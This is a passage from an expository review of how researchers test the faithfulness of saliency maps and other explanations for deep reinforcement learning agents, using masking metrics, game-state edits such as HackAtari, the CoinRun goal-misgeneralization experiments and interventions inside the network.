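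Most of the methods depended on the weights about as much as the best gradient methods do. LIME scored badly on the measure that compares edges, but probably for a harmless reason. It divides a given screen into the same patches regardless of the network, so the patch borders don't move when the weights change.

The blur method had a more serious problem in that its maps barely changed when the output layer was randomised. Huber and colleagues tried replacing the blur with black circles, which made little difference. They also tried scoring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, rather than in all the Q-values, and this made the maps far more dependent on the output layer.

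The arithmetic of a plain DQN helps to explain this. The Q-values are q = Wh + b, where h is the activity of the last hidden layer and W holds the weights of the output layer. If blurring a patch reduces the hidden activity by d, the two scores are

- all actions: ½‖Wd‖²
- chosen action: w_a · d

where w_a is the row of W that belongs to the chosen action. Suppose W is random. The squared changes then add up to roughly a constant times ‖d‖², so the patches that disturb the hidden layer most still tend to score highest. With a single random row, a patch that causes a large disturbance may get a high score, a negative score or almost none.

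The original blur map of a DQN agent therefore largely shows what disturbs the hidden layer. That makes it a poor basis for explaining a move, because the output layer turns the hidden activity into a preference for left or right.

### Revealing pixels in order

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the insertion and deletion tests in *RISE* (2018). Insertion starts with a fully masked image and reveals the pixels in batches, starting with those that score highest on the map, and records the network's output after each batch. If the map gives the important pixels the highest scores, the output rises early and the area under the output curve is large. Deletion starts with the full image and hides the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good map produces a quick drop in output and a small area.

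Suppose a screen has four parts, which contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to an output of 1. The table shows the output as each part appears.

| Order | Start | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.775 |
| Least important first | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.225 |

A random order gives an area of 0.5 on average. The area depends only on the order, so two maps that rank the parts identically get the same area, even if one gives the top part a hundred times the score of the next and the other gives them nearly equal scores.

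Tests of this type remain the usual way to measure faithfulness for agents. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) reports that researchers commonly remove whatever an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops.

### The comparison on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues used insertion on the same four agents and 1,000 states per game. They left out deletion because it works too much like the perturbation methods themselves. Each step revealed 84 of the 7,056 pixel positions. They ran every test with two kinds of mask, black and random noise, and measured two outputs:

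- The Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value on the unmasked screen. This mostly reflects how good the state is.
- The advantage of the chosen action, which they estimated by subtracting the plain average of all the Q-values. This reflects the choice between actions.

They also tuned the methods, trying 4,918 combinations of settings and keeping the best ones that took no more than three seconds per map. They used three versions of LIME, which divide the screen into patches in different ways, so there were seven sets of maps in all. For comparison, they included maps made of random numbers.

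The table gives the best method and its score for each test, with the score of the random maps in brackets.

| Game | Q-value, noise mask | Advantage, noise mask | Q-value, black mask | Advantage, black mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) |
| Breakout | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) |
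| Frostbite | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Blur 0.38 (0.40) | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) |
| Space Invaders | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) |

With noise masks, random maps beat every method on advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Their lead was only 0.02, and their scores varied between states with standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2. This was effectively a tie, which is still a bad result for seven sets of tuned maps.

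The results depended heavily on the type of mask. Seven sets of maps, four games and two outputs gave 56 comparisons with random maps for each mask. The real maps did better in 54 comparisons with black masks but only 21 with noise masks, so a researcher who had tested only with black masks would have concluded that all these methods work.

The choice of output mattered too. In the black-mask tests for three of the games, SARFA was best on advantage, but it never came first on the Q-value. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, Huber and colleagues found that every other method frequently highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. The score is a good indication of how well the game is going, but the agent doesn't need it to choose a direction.

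### Matching the map to the mask

In the main comparison, occlusion used black patches. Huber and colleagues then tried grey patches without changing anything else. These are the Q-value scores for Ms. Pac-Man:

| Map | Tested with black masks | Tested with noise masks |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

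Each version did very well on one test and worse than random numbers on the other. SARFA showed a similar reversal on advantage. With black circles, it scored 1.70 under black masks and −0.74 under noise. With blur, it scored 0.23 under black masks and 1.12 under noise.

A linear example shows how this can happen. If a pixel has brightness x and weight w, replacing it with brightness b lowers the output by w(x − b). Take two pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white:

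| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Effect of black (b = 0) | Effect of grey (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1.0 |

Which pixel is important depends on the colour it is compared with: the ball for black, and the background for grey. The random noise in the test has an average brightness of 0.5, so grey patches rank these pixels in the right order for a noise mask, and black patches rank them in the right order for a black mask. A high score therefore shows mainly that the map and the test use similar baselines to measure importance.

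In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that, for linear models, which methods get the best possible deletion score depends on the mask. If the mask sets pixels to zero, the best methods are occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) and the gradient multiplied by the pixel value. If the mask adds uniform noise instead, the best are plain gradients and SmoothGrad. They also compared more than 15 methods on a large image classifier and found that the deletion ranking changed drastically with the mask, so somebody who wanted to promote a method could choose a mask that suited it.

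Patch size also affects the result. During tuning, Huber and colleagues combined the four versions of the insertion test into one score. Black occlusion scored 6.76 with single-pixel patches, 2.33 with patches two pixels wide, and −0.06 with patches four pixels wide. This drop is expected because the test ranks single pixels, and a coarse map cannot separate the pixels within a patch. The blur method's combined score ranged from 3.08 at a radius of 2 pixels to −3.94 at a radius of 7. A poor score may therefore reflect the settings more than the method.

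Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods answers the general question of which region mattered most for the decision. In Ms. Pac-Man, where covering an object in black works like deleting it, SARFA with black circles answers the narrower question of which objects' presence mattered for the choice of action. They advise researchers to decide on the question before choosing the method and the mask.

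### Screens outside the agent's experience

An agent trained on Atari screens has never received a screen that is half black or covered in noise, so its output on one is weak evidence of how it plays.

The agents in this comparison did respond strangely to the fully masked screen. Some gave it a higher value than the real screen. Others gave it a large negative Q-value, which makes no sense in these four games because the score can only go up. These responses are why some of the areas in the table are negative. Rescaling each curve to run from 0 to 1 is the most natural way to make the curves comparable, but it turned a curve upside down whenever the masked screen had the higher value.

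This problem affects insertion more than deletion because insertion starts from a fully masked image. Picard and colleagues measured how far each partly masked photograph was from the classifier's training data. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside that data, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to it. The ranking of methods under insertion was fairly stable across masks, but Picard and colleagues suspect this is because insertion gives a high score to any map that quickly makes the image look normal again.

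*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for the same reason, and adds that deletion favours sharp maps, while insertion favours more spread-out maps because they also reveal useful details around the main object. Insertion's bias towards spread-out maps may have helped RISE, whose maps are smooth, in the noise-mask tests on Atari. Both tests have drawbacks for perturbation methods, since insertion uses stranger screens and deletion largely repeats the operation that produced the map.

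### XRL-Bench and the case for gradients

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods on DQN agents for Breakout and Pong, and its conclusion seems to settle the matter in favour of gradients. SARFA and blur perturb the screen. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP send information back through the network, the last two to approximate Shapley values.

Two of the four tests set pixels to zero and record how often the agent still picks the same action. Agreement should be low when the test hides the most important pixels and high when it hides the least important. The other two add a little random noise to the most or the least important pixels and measure how much the output changes. Each score is an average over different numbers of altered pixels.

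| Method | Breakout: agreement, important hidden | Breakout: agreement, unimportant hidden | Pong: agreement, important hidden | Pong: agreement, unimportant hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.162 | 0.630 | 0.111 | 0.160 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.260 | 0.655 | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.652 | 0.128 | 0.169 |
| SARFA | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.147 | 0.148 |
| Blur | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.148 | 0.150 |

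In Breakout, the three gradient-based methods were much better at finding pixels the agent didn't need, and they also did better on both noise tests. Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are significantly more faithful and that perturbation methods need a firmer theoretical basis.

The Pong results don't support much of a conclusion. Hiding the pixels that SARFA ranked lowest changed the agent's action just as often as hiding those it ranked highest, and the other methods did only slightly better. Choosing at random among Pong's six actions would match the original action at a rate of about 0.17. The agent seems to have stopped working properly whichever pixels were hidden, so the test could hardly distinguish a good map from a bad one. The comparison also lacks random maps, which would show how a useless method scores.

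Several features of the benchmark favour gradients. Two of the four tests make only small changes to pixels, the kind that gradients describe. Setting pixels to zero is the mask for which integrated gradients is optimal in Picard's linear case. Xiong and colleagues also ranked the pixels both by score and by absolute score, and kept the better result. SARFA and blur produce only positive scores in this benchmark, so their two rankings are identical, and only methods with negative scores could benefit. All methods ran with default settings, although tuning can change the blur method's result completely.

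Their results for games where the agent receives a list of numbers instead of a screen also count against a general rule. LIME, a perturbation method, had the best scores on both noise tests in LunarLander and a commercial basketball game. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the match between method and test, since both concern the action in question. The same explanation would account for much of the gradient methods' success.

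### Later repetitions

Researchers have since repeated comparisons of this kind mainly on image classifiers. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heatmaps for a network that classifies breast scans. The network is a vision transformer, which handles an image as separate patches, so they could remove a patch from the calculation altogether instead of painting over it. These are some of their deletion scores, where lower is better:

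| Map | Black mask | White mask | Patch removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

No method was clearly better than random with black masks, but both methods in the table clearly were when the patches were removed. In this case the maps contained real information that the black mask had hidden, which is a reason not to dismiss the Atari maps just because they tied with random numbers under noise. But the study covers only one network of moderate accuracy, and the convolutional layers of a DQN cannot leave out a patch.

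Recent Atari work has tended to avoid masking scores. Beylier and colleagues repeated their main results with gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method as well as LRP, and checked them against the agents' behaviour. They also computed the maps on the same screens throughout training, so any change in the maps must come from the weights. This has some of the benefits of the randomisation test while using networks that training produced.

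### Attempts to repair the masking test

One remedy is to train on masked images so that they are familiar to the network. ROAR ("remove and retrain") deletes the top-scoring pixels from all the training images, trains a new network on the result and checks how much accuracy it loses. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that the new network is not the one the map was supposed to explain. This objection is even stronger for an agent, because a retrained agent may adopt a different strategy and visit different states. Training an agent for every method and every level of masking would also take a lot of computation.

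ROAD, another procedure, keeps the original network and fills the gaps with estimates based on the surrounding pixels. It also addresses a subtler problem, which is that the shape of a mask can reveal what was there. If a map outlined the ball in Pong perfectly, masking that area would leave a ball-shaped hole where the ball was, and the agent might still hit the ball. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes this problem and checks for such effects by also deleting the same number of elements at random, a control that any masking test could include.

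More realistic fillings can put back the evidence that the test is meant to hide. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test hides the snow and a generative model fills the gap, the model will generate more snow. They instead propose filling the gap with an image optimised so that the network's last hidden layer is as close to zero as possible. This image removed more information than ordinary masks while staying closer to familiar images. But every network needs its own image, and the optimisation may not find the best one. For a DQN, an all-zero hidden layer would leave only the fixed constants b in the formula for the Q-values, and those can still favour one action.

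In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues found that masking scores were statistically unreliable and recommended using more than one. This is sensible but does not always give an answer, because correct tests can disagree. Suppose a Q-value of 1 consists of 0.8 that the network adds if the ball is visible in either of the last two frames, and 0.2 from the score display. One map ranks the newest image of the ball first, and another ranks the score display first.

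| Top-ranked part | Output with only this part | Output with everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in the newest frame | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Score display | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Revealing one part favours the ball, because it restores most of the output, whereas hiding one part favours the score display, because the older image of the ball makes the newest one unnecessary. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that three standard measures, including formal versions of these two, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. Averaging the scores would hide this disagreement. They argue that such measures make different assumptions about what an explanation claims, so the choice between them has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

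A map is easier to test when the right answer is already known. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues train a classifier to respond to a planted pattern and check whether the maps find it. To avoid artificial masks, they replace pixels of the altered image with pixels from the original. Huber and colleagues doubted that such tests would carry over to agents, because agents have no fixed set of labelled images to alter and a planted feature may affect their long-term decisions in unclear ways. Greydanus and colleagues showed that the approach can work in simple cases by adding the expert's move to the screen. But a method that finds an obvious planted signal may still miss the relation between a ball and a paddle.

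In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built a more ambitious test object, two software copies of the Atari console that support gradient methods. The copies exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a reference emulator in all 64 games tested. A researcher can use a gradient method to identify which byte of memory or which joystick input produced a certain pixel, then check the result against the known workings of the machine. They have demonstrated this for the path from the joystick to the screen, but have not yet ranked any methods. Such a ranking would concern a hand-written program, so a method that explains the console correctly could still fail on a trained network.

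## Testing explanations by changing the game

Masking tests give an agent screens that no game would display, so its response is hard to interpret. A researcher with access to the game's code or memory can instead change the game, for example by moving a wall, freezing an opponent or resetting the score. The game then draws the new screen, and the agent can keep playing.

### Editing the state instead of the screen

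An Atari game keeps its state in memory, including the objects' positions, the score and the number of lives. At each step the game draws the screen from this state, the network uses the pixels to choose an action, and the action changes the state. Blurring the ball alters the picture after the game has drawn it, so the ball is still in play and the next frame shows it in full. Moving the ball in memory changes the state before the game draws the screen, so the picture, the bounces and all later frames are consistent.

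Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change, or intervention, by what they alter:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise that people cannot see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the wall in Breakout |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player to a new position |

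Most heatmap methods rely on distortions. In research on causality, an intervention is called "fat-hand" if it disturbs more than the experimenter intended. Whether a change is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. For example, sliding the whole Breakout wall to the left preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle. The slide is therefore a poor test of whether the agent recognises tunnels within easy reach, though it is a fair test of whether the agent recognises them anywhere.

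Editing the state can make the game draw situations that no agent saw in training, such as a score that counts down. If an edit makes an object jump across the screen, an agent with a frame stack still receives older frames that show the object in its previous place, so for a few steps it appears to move extremely fast. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would not work well with recurrent agents, which can remember the earlier ones.

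### The few claims that researchers had tested

Three of the 46 claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey had further experimental support. None of the 21 claims based on gradient maps or the nine based on attention weights did.

The three exceptions show how simple a test can be. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet and made its usual moves. They also inverted a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had learned to do, and failed to clear them. For each action in Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues generated screens in which the agent gave that action a high Q-value. The oxygen was often low whichever action they chose. They suspected that the agent had not learned when to surface, and when they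 let it play, it died mainly from suffocation.

Atrey and colleagues propose a fixed form for claims that names the objects, the representation and the behaviour separately, which makes such tests easier to design. If the agent has learned the representation, the saliency map should look similar after any change that preserves the concept. They tested three claims of their own this way, using A2C agents and Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set every part of the state.

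### The tunnel that lost its highlight

In one Breakout screen, the blur map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which fits the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, and in another version they also mirrored the ball and paddle. The highlight around the tunnel did not keep the same pattern and strength when the tunnel moved.

They then slid the wall sideways. The tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel could have been the reason. They repeated the test with the ball and paddle on the far left, and the results still depended on the tunnel's location.

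This is good evidence against a general claim that the agent identifies tunnels wherever they are, but the agent may aim at a tunnel in the usual place. The experiment also measured the map rather than how the agent played, so it does not show whether the agent still sent the ball through the tunnel after the move.

### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps were often as bright on the score display as on the player. This may be because the agent uses the score to guide its route. Because the game is deterministic, the score could indicate how far along a familiar path the agent is.

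To test this, Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They recorded the reward and the brightness of the display over 1,000 steps and averaged the results over 50 samples. The table shows the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness.

| Displayed score | Correlation, object map | Correlation, blur map |
|---|---|---|
| Resets to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
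| Jumps to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Stays fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 |

The agent earned less reward under all four changes, usually because it died early, but some changes reduced its reward much more than others. The brightness of the score display stayed close to its normal course. Gradient maps gave somewhat higher but still weak correlations, between 0.26 and 0.29.

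Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Neither is a reliable guide, because the p-values are about what 1,000 independent measurements would give, and successive steps of a game are far from independent. The team also set the brightness to zero once an agent had died, which could create some correlation by itself. The size of the correlations matters more here, and even the largest, 0.274, accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

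The map correctly highlighted the score display as important to this agent, since changing the display made it play worse. But the brightness showed almost nothing about how the agent used the number or which changes would hurt its play most.

### Enemies near and far

While watching Amidar, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies were brighter when they were close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. They measured the distance and brightness of each of the five enemies over 1,000 frames. Then they moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away.

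| Map | Correlations in normal play | Correlations after moving enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blur | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |

A negative correlation means that closer enemies were brighter. In normal play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter on the blur map when they were closer, so Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that there was no substantial relation is too strong for that case. However, the relation almost disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. In normal play, a nearby enemy may coincide with other things that affect the map, such as where the player is on the board. Moving the enemy breaks that link, which observation alone cannot do.

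None of this shows that the agent ignores its enemies. The team measured distance as the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap, but an enemy that is close by this measure may be far off along the passages, or moving away.

### Is the map wrong or the reader?

Huber and colleagues point out that a claim may fail either because the map misrepresents the agent or because the person misread the map. They also object that the method takes a lot of human effort, because people have to come up with each hypothesis and check it by hand.

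The enemy case looks mainly like a misreading, at least for the object map, whose numbers barely support the impression that close enemies are brighter. The map correctly marked the score as something the agent relied on, but the explanation of how the agent used it was uncertain. The tunnel case could be a misreading or a fault in the map. To find out, one could fill in the relocated tunnel with bricks and record the agent's action probabilities. If they change a lot although the map is dark there, the map is wrong. If they hardly change, the agent does not respond to a tunnel in that place, and the mistake was to generalise from one screen.

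Atrey and colleagues recommend treating heatmaps as a source of hypotheses rather than as explanations. That advice holds whether an error comes from a faulty heatmap or from a misreading of it, since a person looking at the heatmap cannot tell which has happened.

### Pong without a useful opponent

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) studied agents called SCoBots, which receive a list of objects instead of pixels, calculate relations such as distances, and choose an action with a decision tree. In one typical state, the tree for Pong based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and did not use the ball. This dependence on the opponent's paddle had apparently gone unnoticed for years.

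This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down, with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

The team then tested ordinary deep agents, trained on pixels, in a version of Pong where the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Yet heatmaps of such agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed to show that they played sensibly.

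Hiding the opponent creates a screen the agent has never encountered, so this test alone could exaggerate how much the agent depends on the opponent. A second version, LazyEnemy, avoids this problem by leaving every object visible, but the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that scores dropped here too. They argue that the heatmaps mislead people into thinking the agent attends to all the relevant objects, when it actually uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball.

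The heatmaps were not necessarily wrong, though. Suppose an agent moves its paddle to a weighted average of two heights:

target = w · (height of opponent) + (1 − w) · (height of ball)

In normal play the two heights are almost equal, so every value of w works well. In the changed game, the opponent stops at height 60 while the ball arrives at height 120. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it reaches about 8 pixels above and below its centre.

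| Weight on the opponent, w | Target | Distance from the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 108 | 12 |

The agent misses in all three cases, even when the ball counts four times as much as the opponent. A faithful heatmap of such an agent would highlight both objects, but people still could not predict the failure from it. The failure therefore proves that the agent needs the opponent's paddle, but not that it ignores the ball. The bright patch on the opponent was a clue, but people had no reason to find it suspicious until they knew that the opponent follows the ball.

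Delfosse and colleagues corrected their agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects before training. The new agents did about as well at ordinary Pong, with an average score of 17.5 compared with 17.2 for the original agents, and could also play against an invisible opponent. Agents can therefore play well by following the ball without seeing the opponent, but the original agents had learned an easier rule.

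### The coin in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game from the Procgen collection. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

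The success rate alone would not have revealed this, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

The agents could learn to go for the coin if its position varied during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to go for the coin wherever it was placed.

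In this case, Langosco and colleagues drew gradient maps for the critic's estimate of the state value, and the wall at the end of the level was at least as bright as the coin. A viewer could have suspected that the wall mattered, but could just as easily have concluded that the coin did too. To check, the team compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

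Even this would have been the wrong explanation of the agent's moves, because the critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to move right. The team built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stayed there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. No particular pixels represent "right", so it is unclear what a heatmap of the actor should highlight.

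Two of their maze experiments point to further limits of heatmaps. In one, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The original line's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap of a training maze would look the same whichever the agent had learned to follow. In the other experiment, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures, displayed in the corner, of keys it already held. A heatmap with bright keys would be compatible with valuing keys for their own sake or as a means to open chests. A maze with spare keys can separate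 these explanations. Another option is to look inside the network, as *Understanding RL Vision* did with a CoinRun agent that it also edited.

### Making Atari games easier

If an agent does badly in an altered game, the new game may simply be harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked for changes that make a game easier, or at least no harder, for people. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites selected bytes of the console's memory while the game runs. It offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a motorway, one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, another removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player. A third moves the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, a change that people often fail to notice.

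They compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games and one variation of each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. People did better on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that never stop chasing the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation had a new maze.

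The agents did much worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. It used a larger network than the others, and its average across all the variations stayed above the human level. Agents that received lists of objects coped well with new colours but failed at most changes to the gameplay. SCoBots did best among them, losing less than 30% of their performance on nine games.

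Everyone played the original game first, so some of the human improvement may come from practice. That would make the gap between humans and agents look larger, but it does not explain why the agents got worse. The agents' failures are also harder to interpret. Blüml and colleagues take them as proof of shortcuts, which they describe as choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. There is evidence for a particular shortcut in Pong. In Freeway, however, an agent that times its steps by the movement of the cars might fail when the cars stop, even though that movement is a good reason to act in the original game. A drop in score shows that the policy depends on something the variation changed, but identifying what requires changing one thing at a time. Blüml and colleagues discuss only Pong as evidence on whether heatmaps had revealed these dependences, so the question remains open for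 the other games.

### Training agents to test an attention measure

Researchers can also use altered games constructively, to check whether a measure of attention tracks behaviour. One way, subtler than planting hint pixels, is to keep the screen much the same and change what earns reward. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, trained 50 A2C agents on each of three versions of Pong:

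- Version 0 is ordinary Pong with one ball.
- Version 1 adds a second ball that never earns or costs anything.
- Version 2 makes the second ball count: the agent gains a point for hitting it and loses one for missing it.

Their measures start from the last hidden layer of the agent's network. For each of 150 frames, they use relevance propagation to find the units that account for 90% of the relevance there, and draw a separate heatmap for each unit. The attention on an object o is then

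h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · R̄ₒᵏ(x)

where X is the set of frames, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of unit k in frame x, and R̄ₒᵏ(x) is the average relevance of the object's pixels on that unit's heatmap, leaving out pixels with no relevance.

Averaging relevance over an object's relevant pixels can rank objects differently from adding it up. Suppose a ball has 4 relevant pixels with a relevance of 0.10 each, and a paddle has 40 with 0.05 each. The ball has the higher average (0.10 against 0.05), but the paddle has the higher total (2.0 against 0.4). The group switched to totals when they extended the method in 2025, so numbers from the two versions are not comparable.

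Another measure records which objects the same unit responds to together. In all three versions, the common combinations were one or both balls alone, balls with the agent's paddle, and balls with the opponent's paddle. This answers a small part of the objection that heatmaps treat each part of the screen separately, but it does not show whether the unit computes a distance, a direction or something else.

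To compare attention with behaviour, the team set up 100 situations in which both balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention. Version 1 agents gave some attention to the worthless ball and sometimes went for it, so the measure reflected a behaviour that brought no reward. Beylier and colleagues later repeated the test with the balls' colours swapped, and the agents' preferences did not change. The agents must therefore have told the balls apart by something other than colour, perhaps by how they moved.

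This is better support than a picture that looks right, but the reward rules shaped both the attention and the behaviour. Agreement across three versions of a game is therefore weaker evidence than the test with recoloured bricks in Breakout, where the maps revealed what the agents depended on. The 2025 work also found that attention in Breakout moved from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle before the agents' scores improved noticeably, so the measure provided information that was not yet visible in the scores.

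In the same study, Beylier and colleagues applied the method to a simulated arm with 26 muscles. The agent had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. It received both images and signals about the position of its joints, and it relied more on the joint signals. They suspected that the agent had learned where the buttons were and no longer needed to see them. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random, and these agents paid significantly more attention to the buttons.

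The result fits the explanation, but the new agents performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4. Some of the extra attention could therefore be because the task was harder and they had not mastered it. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the original agents, without retraining them, and record whether they press where the buttons used to be.

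## Testing explanations by intervening inside the network

Changing the game can show that an agent depends on an object, but not how the network represents that object. A researcher who has the network's weights can read the activity of its hidden units, change some of it, and run the rest of the network with the changed values.

### Four techniques

| Technique | Procedure | What a positive result supports |
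|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a simple classifier to predict a fact from the activity | The information is present |
| Ablation | Set part of the activity to zero or to its average | The network needs that part in the situations tested |
| Activation patching | Copy part of the activity from a run on a different input | The difference between the two inputs affects the output through that part |
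| Steering | Add a chosen list of numbers, a vector, to the activity | A push in that direction can change the output |

Most probes are linear. For each possible answer k, a linear probe computes a score wₖ · g, where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights. It then picks the answer with the highest score.

A hypothetical Pong agent has two hidden units. Unit A tracks the height of the ball, unit B tracks the height of the opponent's paddle, and the output layer uses only B. The two heights are almost equal in normal play, so a probe can predict the ball's height from either unit. Setting A to its average does not change the agent's actions, but replacing B's value with one from a frame in which the opponent's paddle is higher makes the agent move up. The probe shows that the network encodes the ball's height, but only the interventions show that the agent follows the opponent's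 paddle.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model that learned a board game by reinforcement learning. Whose turn it was could be read perfectly from the model's activity, but shifting the activity along the direction that encoded the turn did not by itself drive the choice of move.

One weakness of steering is that the push may be unlike anything the network does naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured this in two language models in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change between the two kinds of input, and vectors of natural length had little effect. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses it.

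### Blinding a CoinRun agent

The researchers who edited a CoinRun agent in 2020 had given it a network without memory, which chose each action from a single image. They explained the critic's value estimate by the activity of a hidden layer instead of by pixels. If a is the activity of that layer and F(a) is the resulting estimate, integrated gradients give the scores

a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

which add up to F(a) − F(0). The team condensed the layer's 32 channels into a few features and named each one after looking at the image patches that activated it most. An interface then coloured the screen by feature, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left, and showed whether each raised or lowered the estimate.

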